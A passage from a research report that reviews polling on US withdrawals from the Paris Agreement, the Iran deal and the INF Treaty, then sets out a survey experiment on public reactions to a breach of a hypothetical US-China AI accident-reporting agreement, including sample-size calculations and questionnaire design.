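| Iran deal | 60% | 60% | 66% | 63% |

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement. In that year's survey of 2,020 adults, which began less than four weeks later, support for the agreement had fallen by 9 points. By the 2018 survey, which came after the US left the Iran deal, support for that deal had risen by 6 points.

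Each series can serve as a rough control for the other. In 2017 support for Paris fell by 9 points while support for the Iran deal stayed the same, so the cause of the fall was probably specific to Paris. In 2018 support for both rose by 6 points, although the United States had just left only the Iran deal, so the rise probably had little to do with the exit. Support for an active American role in the world also rose that year, from 63% to 70%, and Americans became more positive about trade. Smeltz and colleagues interpret these changes as the public moving away from Trump's foreign policy.

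This comparison assumes that opinion on the two agreements would have moved together without the exits, which nobody can check. The president, the news about Iran and worries about the climate were all changing at once, and there was no group of Americans unexposed to the exits to compare against. A poll series can rule out a collapse in support, but it cannot isolate the effect of a breach as a survey experiment can.

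Trump ordered the second US exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, and public support did not collapse then either. In November 2016, 69% of registered voters wanted the United States to participate and 13% did not (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2017, *69% of American voters support the Paris Agreement*). In November 2025, 77% of 990 registered voters supported participation, and 64% opposed Trump's decision to leave (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2025, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). The increase may be partly due to question wording, because 18% took neither side in 2016.

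A 2025 ecoAmerica survey of 1,120 Americans found that a narrower majority, 53%, opposed the withdrawal. EPIC's *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important* describes another 2025 poll, in which less than a quarter of Americans supported the withdrawal and Trump's other environmental rollbacks. Both results could be accurate if many people have no firm view and give one only when pressed.

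### What party leaders changed

Over the long run, opinion on the Paris Agreement fits what we would expect if people were following their party's leaders, with the two parties moving apart. If the breach itself had turned people against the agreement, support should have fallen in both parties. Republican support fell from 57% in 2016 to 37% just after the 2017 withdrawal announcement and was still only 45% in 2023, while Democratic support was 87% in 2016 and 88% in 2023.

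The evidence from the first few weeks is less clear. Friedhoff and Goldsmith (2017), in *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It*, report that Democratic support also fell that summer, to 73%, and that support among independents fell from 68% to 58%. Loyalty to Trump can't explain the drop among Democrats. Perhaps some of them saw no point in saying that the country should take part in an agreement it was leaving, but respondents were not asked why.

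Republicans were also divided by their view of Trump. In 2017, 23% of those with a very favourable view of him wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement, compared with 53% of other Republicans. Some of that gap may have existed before he announced the exit, because people who disliked climate agreements had a reason to like him.

The 2025 climate poll gives a cleaner comparison because it asked the same voters both questions. Among liberal and moderate Republicans, 79% supported participation in the Paris Agreement, but only 53% opposed Trump's decision to leave it. Among conservative Republicans, 47% supported participation and 25% opposed leaving. Among liberal Democrats, 97% supported participation and 96% opposed leaving. At least a fifth of Republicans in each group therefore supported the agreement but did not oppose their own president's decision to leave it.

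Republican opinion on the INF Treaty shifted similarly. In the Maryland survey, which left out party positions, 55% of Republicans preferred to stay, so at most 45% wanted to withdraw. Later in February, after the president's announcement, 72% of Republicans supported leaving, according to Smeltz's *Scholars vs the Public*. The two surveys used different questions, and only the Maryland respondents had read a briefing, so the announcement probably accounts for only part of the gap of at least 27 points. But 90% of Republicans in the later survey still wanted the United States and Russia to agree on limits to nuclear weapons. Smeltz concludes that Republicans were backing their president more than rejecting arms control.

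Trump had less influence on views of the Iran deal. In October 2017, 48% of Republicans opposed withdrawing and 47% supported it. By the following May, after months of criticism from Trump, 51% wanted to withdraw. In the Chicago Council's polls, 48% of Republicans supported participation in 2017 and 55% in 2023. But Iran Times (2018) reported that in a HuffPost and YouGov poll, the gap between Trump voters and Clinton voters grew significantly when people were reminded that Trump had just withdrawn.

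Opinion changed much more when Trump made a deal with Iran himself. After a war that began in February 2026, the two governments signed an interim agreement on 17 June. Within days, YouGov (2026) found that 53% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats supported the deal. Fourteen months earlier, 40% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats had supported an agreement like the 2015 one. The new deal had different terms and was meant to end a war, and 44% of Americans had no opinion on it. Still, its terms alone are unlikely to explain why the parties switched sides.

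Partisanship also affects whether people expect their own government to comply. In May 2026, 77% of Republicans but 30% of Democrats were confident that the United States would keep a new nuclear deal with Iran, according to Smeltz and El Baz (2026), in *Americans Say the Iran War Is Bad for the United States*. They suggest the US exit from the earlier deal in 2018 is one reason for the doubts. Overall, 48% were confident that the United States would comply and 18% that Iran would.

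### Hawks, doves and accusations of cheating

A president's reputation can matter as well as his party. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) model how the Senate decides on an arms control treaty. The president knows whether the other country is likely to comply, but most senators do not. A very dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so his signature does little to reassure them. A more hawkish president's signature is more reassuring because he would sign only if he expected compliance.

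A dovish president can win over the Senate by getting a hawkish expert's support, usually in return for more military spending elsewhere. Barack Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, and the Senate approved New START by 71 to 26. It had approved a broadly similar treaty under George W. Bush with no votes against.

The model leaves out voters, but its logic suggests that a hawk's accusation of cheating should persuade people less than a dove's, because a hawk who has always disliked an agreement might accuse the other side whether or not it had cheated. By this reasoning, Obama's 2014 accusation against Russia was stronger evidence than Trump's in 2018. Republican voters do not seem to have reasoned this way, since most of them backed Trump's exit.

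An AI agreement might start with support in both parties and then lose it. In the 2023 Chicago Council survey, 70% of Americans, including 67% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats, wanted the United States to join a treaty limiting military uses of AI. The Paris Agreement also had majority support in both parties in 2016. Trump signed the current AI commitments, so Republicans have a reason to support them for now. But the polls on Paris and the INF Treaty suggest that many would accept a withdrawal if he blamed Beijing for it.

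### Why majorities did not stop the withdrawals

In every Chicago Council survey in the table, at least 60% of Americans supported participating in both agreements. Between 2016 and early 2025, the United States joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined it under Joe Biden and began leaving again. The exits and the return followed presidential elections rather than swings in public support.

Few people base their vote on treaties. In a November 2025 climate survey, 1% of registered voters named global warming as their most important issue. Shortly before the Senate voted on New START in 2010, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, according to a Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite. After the 2017 announcement that the US would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, 37% of independents did not feel strongly either way about the withdrawal, according to Jackson Free Press.

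Trump also had little to fear from his own supporters. He had campaigned on leaving Paris, and most of his strongest admirers agreed with him. They were more divided over the Iran deal, with 44% wanting the US to participate in 2017 (Kafura and Dingwall 2017, *Americans Support Continued US Participation in Iran Deal*). Public disapproval matters less to a president if it comes mostly from people who were never going to vote for him.

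Obama had joined both agreements without a Senate vote, so Trump could legally leave them on his own authority despite majority support. Kreps and colleagues argue that growing polarisation encourages Democratic presidents to avoid Senate ratification, because Republican senators have become harder to win over. But Trump also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5.

Six in ten Americans wanted to return to the Iran deal, according to The Iran Primer, but that support was not enough to restore it. Talks stalled in September 2022, partly because Iran wanted the UN nuclear agency to close an investigation. After the United States left the deal, Iranian public opinion and government policy both turned against its limits, and the polls cannot show which influenced the other.

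## Designing an experiment on a broken AI agreement

There seems to be no published study, preprint or public study plan up to late 2026 in which researchers tell people that somebody has broken an AI agreement and then ask whether they still support it.

### The nearest studies

Some experiments have tested what kind of AI agreement people want. Between June and August 2024, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals that varied in how many countries took part, who wrote the proposal, which risks it covered and how strongly it was enforced. They cared most about broad participation and also liked some forms of enforcement, which suggests they were thinking about compliance. But no proposal in this experiment, or in the one by Lundgren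 and Tallberg, described a member breaking the agreement.

The most direct sign of conditional support on AI comes from a Gallup poll. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, but 53% were in favour when asked to suppose that other nations developed them first. Building these weapons breaks no treaty, so the 14-point rise shows how people respond to a rival's progress, not to its cheating.

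*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment on autonomous weapons with 2,500 Americans, who also answered questions about international cooperation, but the experiment does not appear to have included a breach. Schweinberger's experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China tested how rhetoric accusing China of breaking its trade promises affects attitudes to cooperation between the two countries. They are a useful model for an AI study because people in both countries responded to the same kind of accusation.

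In an informal pilot reported in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, about 40 people were asked to imagine being the US president. In the scenario, their advisers told them that China had made an AI breakthrough and was trying to hide what it was doing, and recommended a military strike. China deceived the United States but broke no agreement, and a sample that small could detect only a very large effect.

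A public registry of experiments lists several study plans on AI policy. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* will measure support for global cooperation on AI after people read different information about the technology. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* surveys roughly 1,500 Americans on when they would accept autonomous weapons or AI judges. Neither plan mentions a broken agreement. But researchers can keep parts of a plan private, so someone may already be preparing such an experiment.

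### Writing the agreement and the breach

The agreement should be short enough to read in half a minute and close to what governments might really sign. This one extends the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September, adding a deadline and inspectors. Everyone in the experiment would read it:

> In 2028, the United States and China sign an agreement about serious AI accidents, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers. Each government promises to tell the other about every serious accident in its country within three days. International inspectors can visit large AI data centres and read company records to check. There is no penalty for breaking the agreement, and either country can leave.

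Most respondents would then read what happened next. Here is a version in which China partly complies and the evidence is uncertain:

> Two years later, the inspectors say that China has probably had five serious accidents and that its government reported only two of them. They cannot be certain, because some company records are missing. Since then, China's government has not changed how it reports accidents. The US government has reported every serious accident in the United States on time.

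A computer would pick one option at random from each row of the following table, which gives 24 versions of the breach (3 × 2 × 2 × 2).

| What varies | Options |
|---|---|
| Who breaks the agreement | China's government; the US government; an American developer that hides accidents from the US government |
| How fully | Two of five accidents reported; none reported |
| How certain the evidence is | Inspectors have confirmed it from company records; inspectors cannot be certain because records are missing |
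| What happens afterwards | Every accident since then reported on time; no change |

Each combination has to make sense. If the accused government handed over the missing reports, it would be admitting the breach and the evidence would no longer be uncertain, so the correction covers only later accidents. The text also states that the other country has complied, because otherwise some readers would assume that both sides were cheating. It leaves out any denial or excuse from the accused government, because those replies themselves change opinion, as Morse and Pratt found. A researcher studying them would need to vary them separately.

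The results would apply only to agreements about sharing information. To study limits on AI development, researchers could replace the accident reports with the terms of a pause between the United States and China set out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In that scenario, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The paper argues that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats late catches up with the frontier faster than one that cheats early. Researchers could also vary the year when cheating begins, to see whether people worry more about late cheating.

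### Two groups that read about no breach

One group should read only the agreement. Another should read that the inspectors found five serious accidents in each country and that both governments reported all of them on time. The experiment needs both groups because each allows a different comparison with people who read about a breach.

Suppose 70% of people want to stay in the agreement when they know that everyone complies, 58% when they are told nothing about compliance, and 55% when they read that China has cheated. (These numbers are invented.) A researcher who compared the last group only with the first would report that the breach lowered support by 15 points. That would exaggerate the effect of the news in real life, where many Americans already expect China to cheat. A researcher who compared it only with the group told nothing would report a fall of 3 points and might conclude that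 people hardly care about cheating, even though suspicion of cheating had already lowered support by 12 points.

The difference between 58% and 70% is the support an agreement could gain if inspectors showed that everyone was complying and people believed them.

### The questions

The climate questionnaire in Tingley and Tomz's *Appendix to “The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support”* is a good model. It begins with questions about party and climate policy. People then read about the pledge on one page, what the government did on the next and, in some groups, what other countries said about it on a third. After each page, they answer questions that check their understanding. A review page repeats the story in a few bullet points just above the final question, so that nobody has to answer from memory.

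An AI version could open by asking about party and about how much people trust China, since answers given after the story might be a reaction to it. After the review page it would ask:

1. Should the United States stay in this agreement or leave it? If it leaves, the two governments will have no agreement about AI accidents. (Definitely stay, probably stay, not sure, probably leave, definitely leave)
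2. As long as it stays, should the United States keep telling China about every serious accident? (Definitely, probably, not sure, probably not, definitely not)
3. Taking everything into account, do you approve or disapprove of how the US government has handled this agreement? (Approve strongly, approve somewhat, neither, disapprove somewhat, disapprove strongly)
4. Should those responsible for the missing reports face a penalty? (Same options as question 2)
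5. Should the US government stop American companies from selling advanced computer chips to China? (Same options)
6. Which would you most like to see? (This agreement as it is, a similar agreement with stricter inspections, only American rules, no rules)

Questions 1 and 2 measure support for the agreement, question 3 measures approval of the government, and questions 4 and 5 measure the wish to punish. Question 4 makes sense only to people who have read about a breach, but it works for any violator. Everyone can answer question 5, so researchers can subtract the support for a chip ban that existed before any breach.

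Question 1 states the alternative because support for a proposal can change greatly with what people compare it to. Question 6 separates people who have given up on AI agreements from people who want a tougher one. The computer should show the three outcomes in random order, because people who have just demanded a penalty may feel obliged to judge the agreement harshly too.

### How many people the experiment needs

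A study can go wrong by reporting an effect that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of the first error when there is no effect (5% significance) and a 20% risk of the second when the effect is as large as they expect (80% power). For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

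where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares expected to say yes in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If 65% of one group and 55% of the other support the agreement, each group needs 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2475) / 0.10², or about 370 people. If the shares are 65% and 60%, each group needs about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

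Testing whether an effect differs between two situations requires even more people. Suppose that confirmed evidence lowers support by 10 points more than uncertain evidence when China is the violator, but by only 5 points more when the United States is. To detect that 5-point difference between the effects, the researcher compares four groups, and the formula adds up four terms instead of two. With support of 65% and 55% in the Chinese case and 65% and 60% in the American one, the sum is 0.9425, and each group needs about 3,000 people, for a total of about 12,000.

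*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered 2026 experiment on a different AI topic, has a planned sample of 250 people in each main group. If it measured support for an agreement, and support started at 65%, groups of that size could reliably detect only falls of about 12 points or more. When Americans read that their own country was violating international law, opinion usually moved by 4 to 12 points, so a breach experiment would need more people. Most of Tingley and Tomz's groups had about 400 people, which was plenty to detect the 22-point effect of criticism after partial compliance but too few to detect effects of 3 or 4 points.

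A workable plan would have 7,500 people, with 1,500 in each of the two groups that read about no breach and 1,500 for each of the three violators. It could detect differences of about 5 points between any two of these groups. Each of the other three features, such as whether the breach was partial or complete, would divide the 4,500 people who read about a breach into two groups of 2,250. That is enough to detect a difference of about 4 points, averaged over all the violators. The sample would be too small to detect whether confirmed evidence matters more when China is accused than when the United States is, unless the gap were about 10 points or more.

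With many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Four features and three outcomes make 12 tests. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Researchers can reduce this risk by registering one or two main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Readers who miss the point

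In each of Tingley and Tomz's experiments, 18% or 19% of respondents got more than a fifth of the comprehension questions wrong. In an AI study, such people would wrongly answer questions like "How many of the five accidents did China's government report?", and they would make the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of each group took in nothing they read and the news lowered support by 10 points among everyone else, support would fall by only 8 points overall, and detecting that would take about 580 people in each group rather than 370.

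Dropping these people from the analysis is risky. Readers who are furious about China may click through faster, and removing them would leave a calmer group than the one it is being compared with. Tingley and Tomz's respondents also had more to answer if they had read foreign criticism, so passing was not equally hard for everyone. It is safer to test attention before random assignment, remove people who fail at that stage, and keep everyone else. If a fifth failed, the plan above would require recruiting about 9,400 people.

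A livelier presentation may not solve the problem. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compares an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text and a long text with images. The video did less well than the researchers expected.

### The name of a disliked country

Many Americans who see China named in a scenario react to the country before they read about the breach. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys about AI governance in the United States and China, in which each public trusted its own government most and its rival least. If many respondents told that every country complies said at a later check that China had probably cheated anyway, they had not believed the scenario, and comparing them with the group told of a breach would understate the breach's effect.

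To test whether naming China affects the result, researchers can give a random part of the sample a version in which the violator is "another country that signed the agreement". If the breach reduces support by about the same amount in both versions, the name isn't driving the result. Leaving China's name out of every version would be a mistake, because the reaction to China is part of what officials need to know, and many Americans would guess China anyway. Researchers could ask at the end which country people had in mind.

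The identity of an opponent doesn't always affect public support. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which support for such weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. However, the experiment compared kinds of enemy, and people may feel much more strongly about a particular country.

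### Choices with no way to say no

A forced choice between two agreements can hide a collapse in support, as in the coal experiment. A study may have this problem if it reports which features people prefer but not how many would accept any of the proposals.

Researchers can let people reject both options, or have them rate each one separately. Gallego and colleagues collected ratings as well as choices, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. The stay-or-leave question in the sample questionnaire avoids the problem because "leave" is one of the answers. A conjoint experiment could follow it to find out which changes would win back the people who want to leave.

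### Answers in countries where criticism is risky

Surveying Chinese citizens as well as Americans would be valuable because the agreement needs both governments. But Chinese respondents may hesitate to write that Beijing broke its word. Signs of such hesitation include very high approval in every group, many people leaving the survey at the sensitive question, and wrong answers to easy factual questions about their own government, which most Chinese respondents gave in the coal experiment.

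A list experiment gives people some privacy when they answer a sensitive question. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I read the news every day", and each person reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "My government should admit its mistakes on AI". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agreed with the sensitive statement, yet nobody has revealed an individual answer. This method is less precise than asking directly. If the counts typically vary by about one statement either way, a list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 2 for a direct question.

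Researchers should leave out any question that could get respondents into trouble for answering honestly. Asking Chinese respondents only about American breaches would be safer for them, and many would probably answer more freely. Researchers could then learn about conditional support in China, but not whether Beijing would face a backlash at home for its own breach.

### Effects that fade

A person who reads about a breach and answers survey questions two minutes later may have forgotten it by the following week. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* quotes an argument that what matters for politics is whether effects last "weeks, or months, not minutes". Effects may fade partly because some people at first give the answer they think the researchers want.

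The evidence on how quickly effects fade comes from studies on other topics. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues estimate in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. In *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), researchers shifted people's beliefs, such as their expectations of a recession, by first showing them a number. About nine days later, the effect was still detectable but considerably smaller.

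Repetition slows the fading for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study of 2,588 people surveyed five times over about ten weeks. After a week, durability was 32% for one message and 83% for three. Three messages did not persuade more people initially, however, and the difference had disappeared by eight weeks, when only 6–8% of people were still persuaded. A breach that stayed in the news for a month might therefore have longer-lasting effects than one that people read about once. The effects might also last because people may remember an event, such as a broken promise, better than an argument. An experiment in which people read about a breach only once can't settle either point, and Baum and colleagues warn that measuring how repeated exposure adds up would take an unrealistic number of respondents.

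A follow-up survey can at least measure how much of the first effect remains. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers invited participants back at least four weeks later for what looked like an unrelated study. Eighty-two percent returned, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups. Comparing dropout rates is essential. If people angered by the breach were less likely to return, support would seem to recover only because the angriest respondents had left.

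Both surveys could include a general question, such as whether the United States should have an agreement with China about reporting AI accidents. The second survey would not mention the story. Follow-ups after a week and a month would show the speed of the decline.

The follow-up also raises the number of people needed. The anchoring study got 72.5% of its participants back, so researchers would have to start with between 1,800 and 2,030 people in each group to end with 1,470. If only about a third of a 10-point fall lasted a week, they would need some 4,000 people in each group to return to detect the remaining 3 points, which means starting with around 5,000 or more. Researchers could afford that for one comparison at most, and the best choice is probably a confirmed Chinese breach against full compliance.

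A realistic story creates one more difficulty, because respondents might believe that China really hid accidents, and researchers should normally correct such beliefs at the end of a survey. A correction after the first survey would undo the effect that the follow-up is meant to measure, but waiting a month would leave thousands of people misinformed. Researchers could avoid the deception by setting the story in 2028 and telling respondents that it is imaginary, though people may forget an imaginary breach more easily than a real one. If the United States or China misses a commitment that both have announced, researchers could give accurate reports of it to a random half of the sample and follow both halves for months without having to correct anything.
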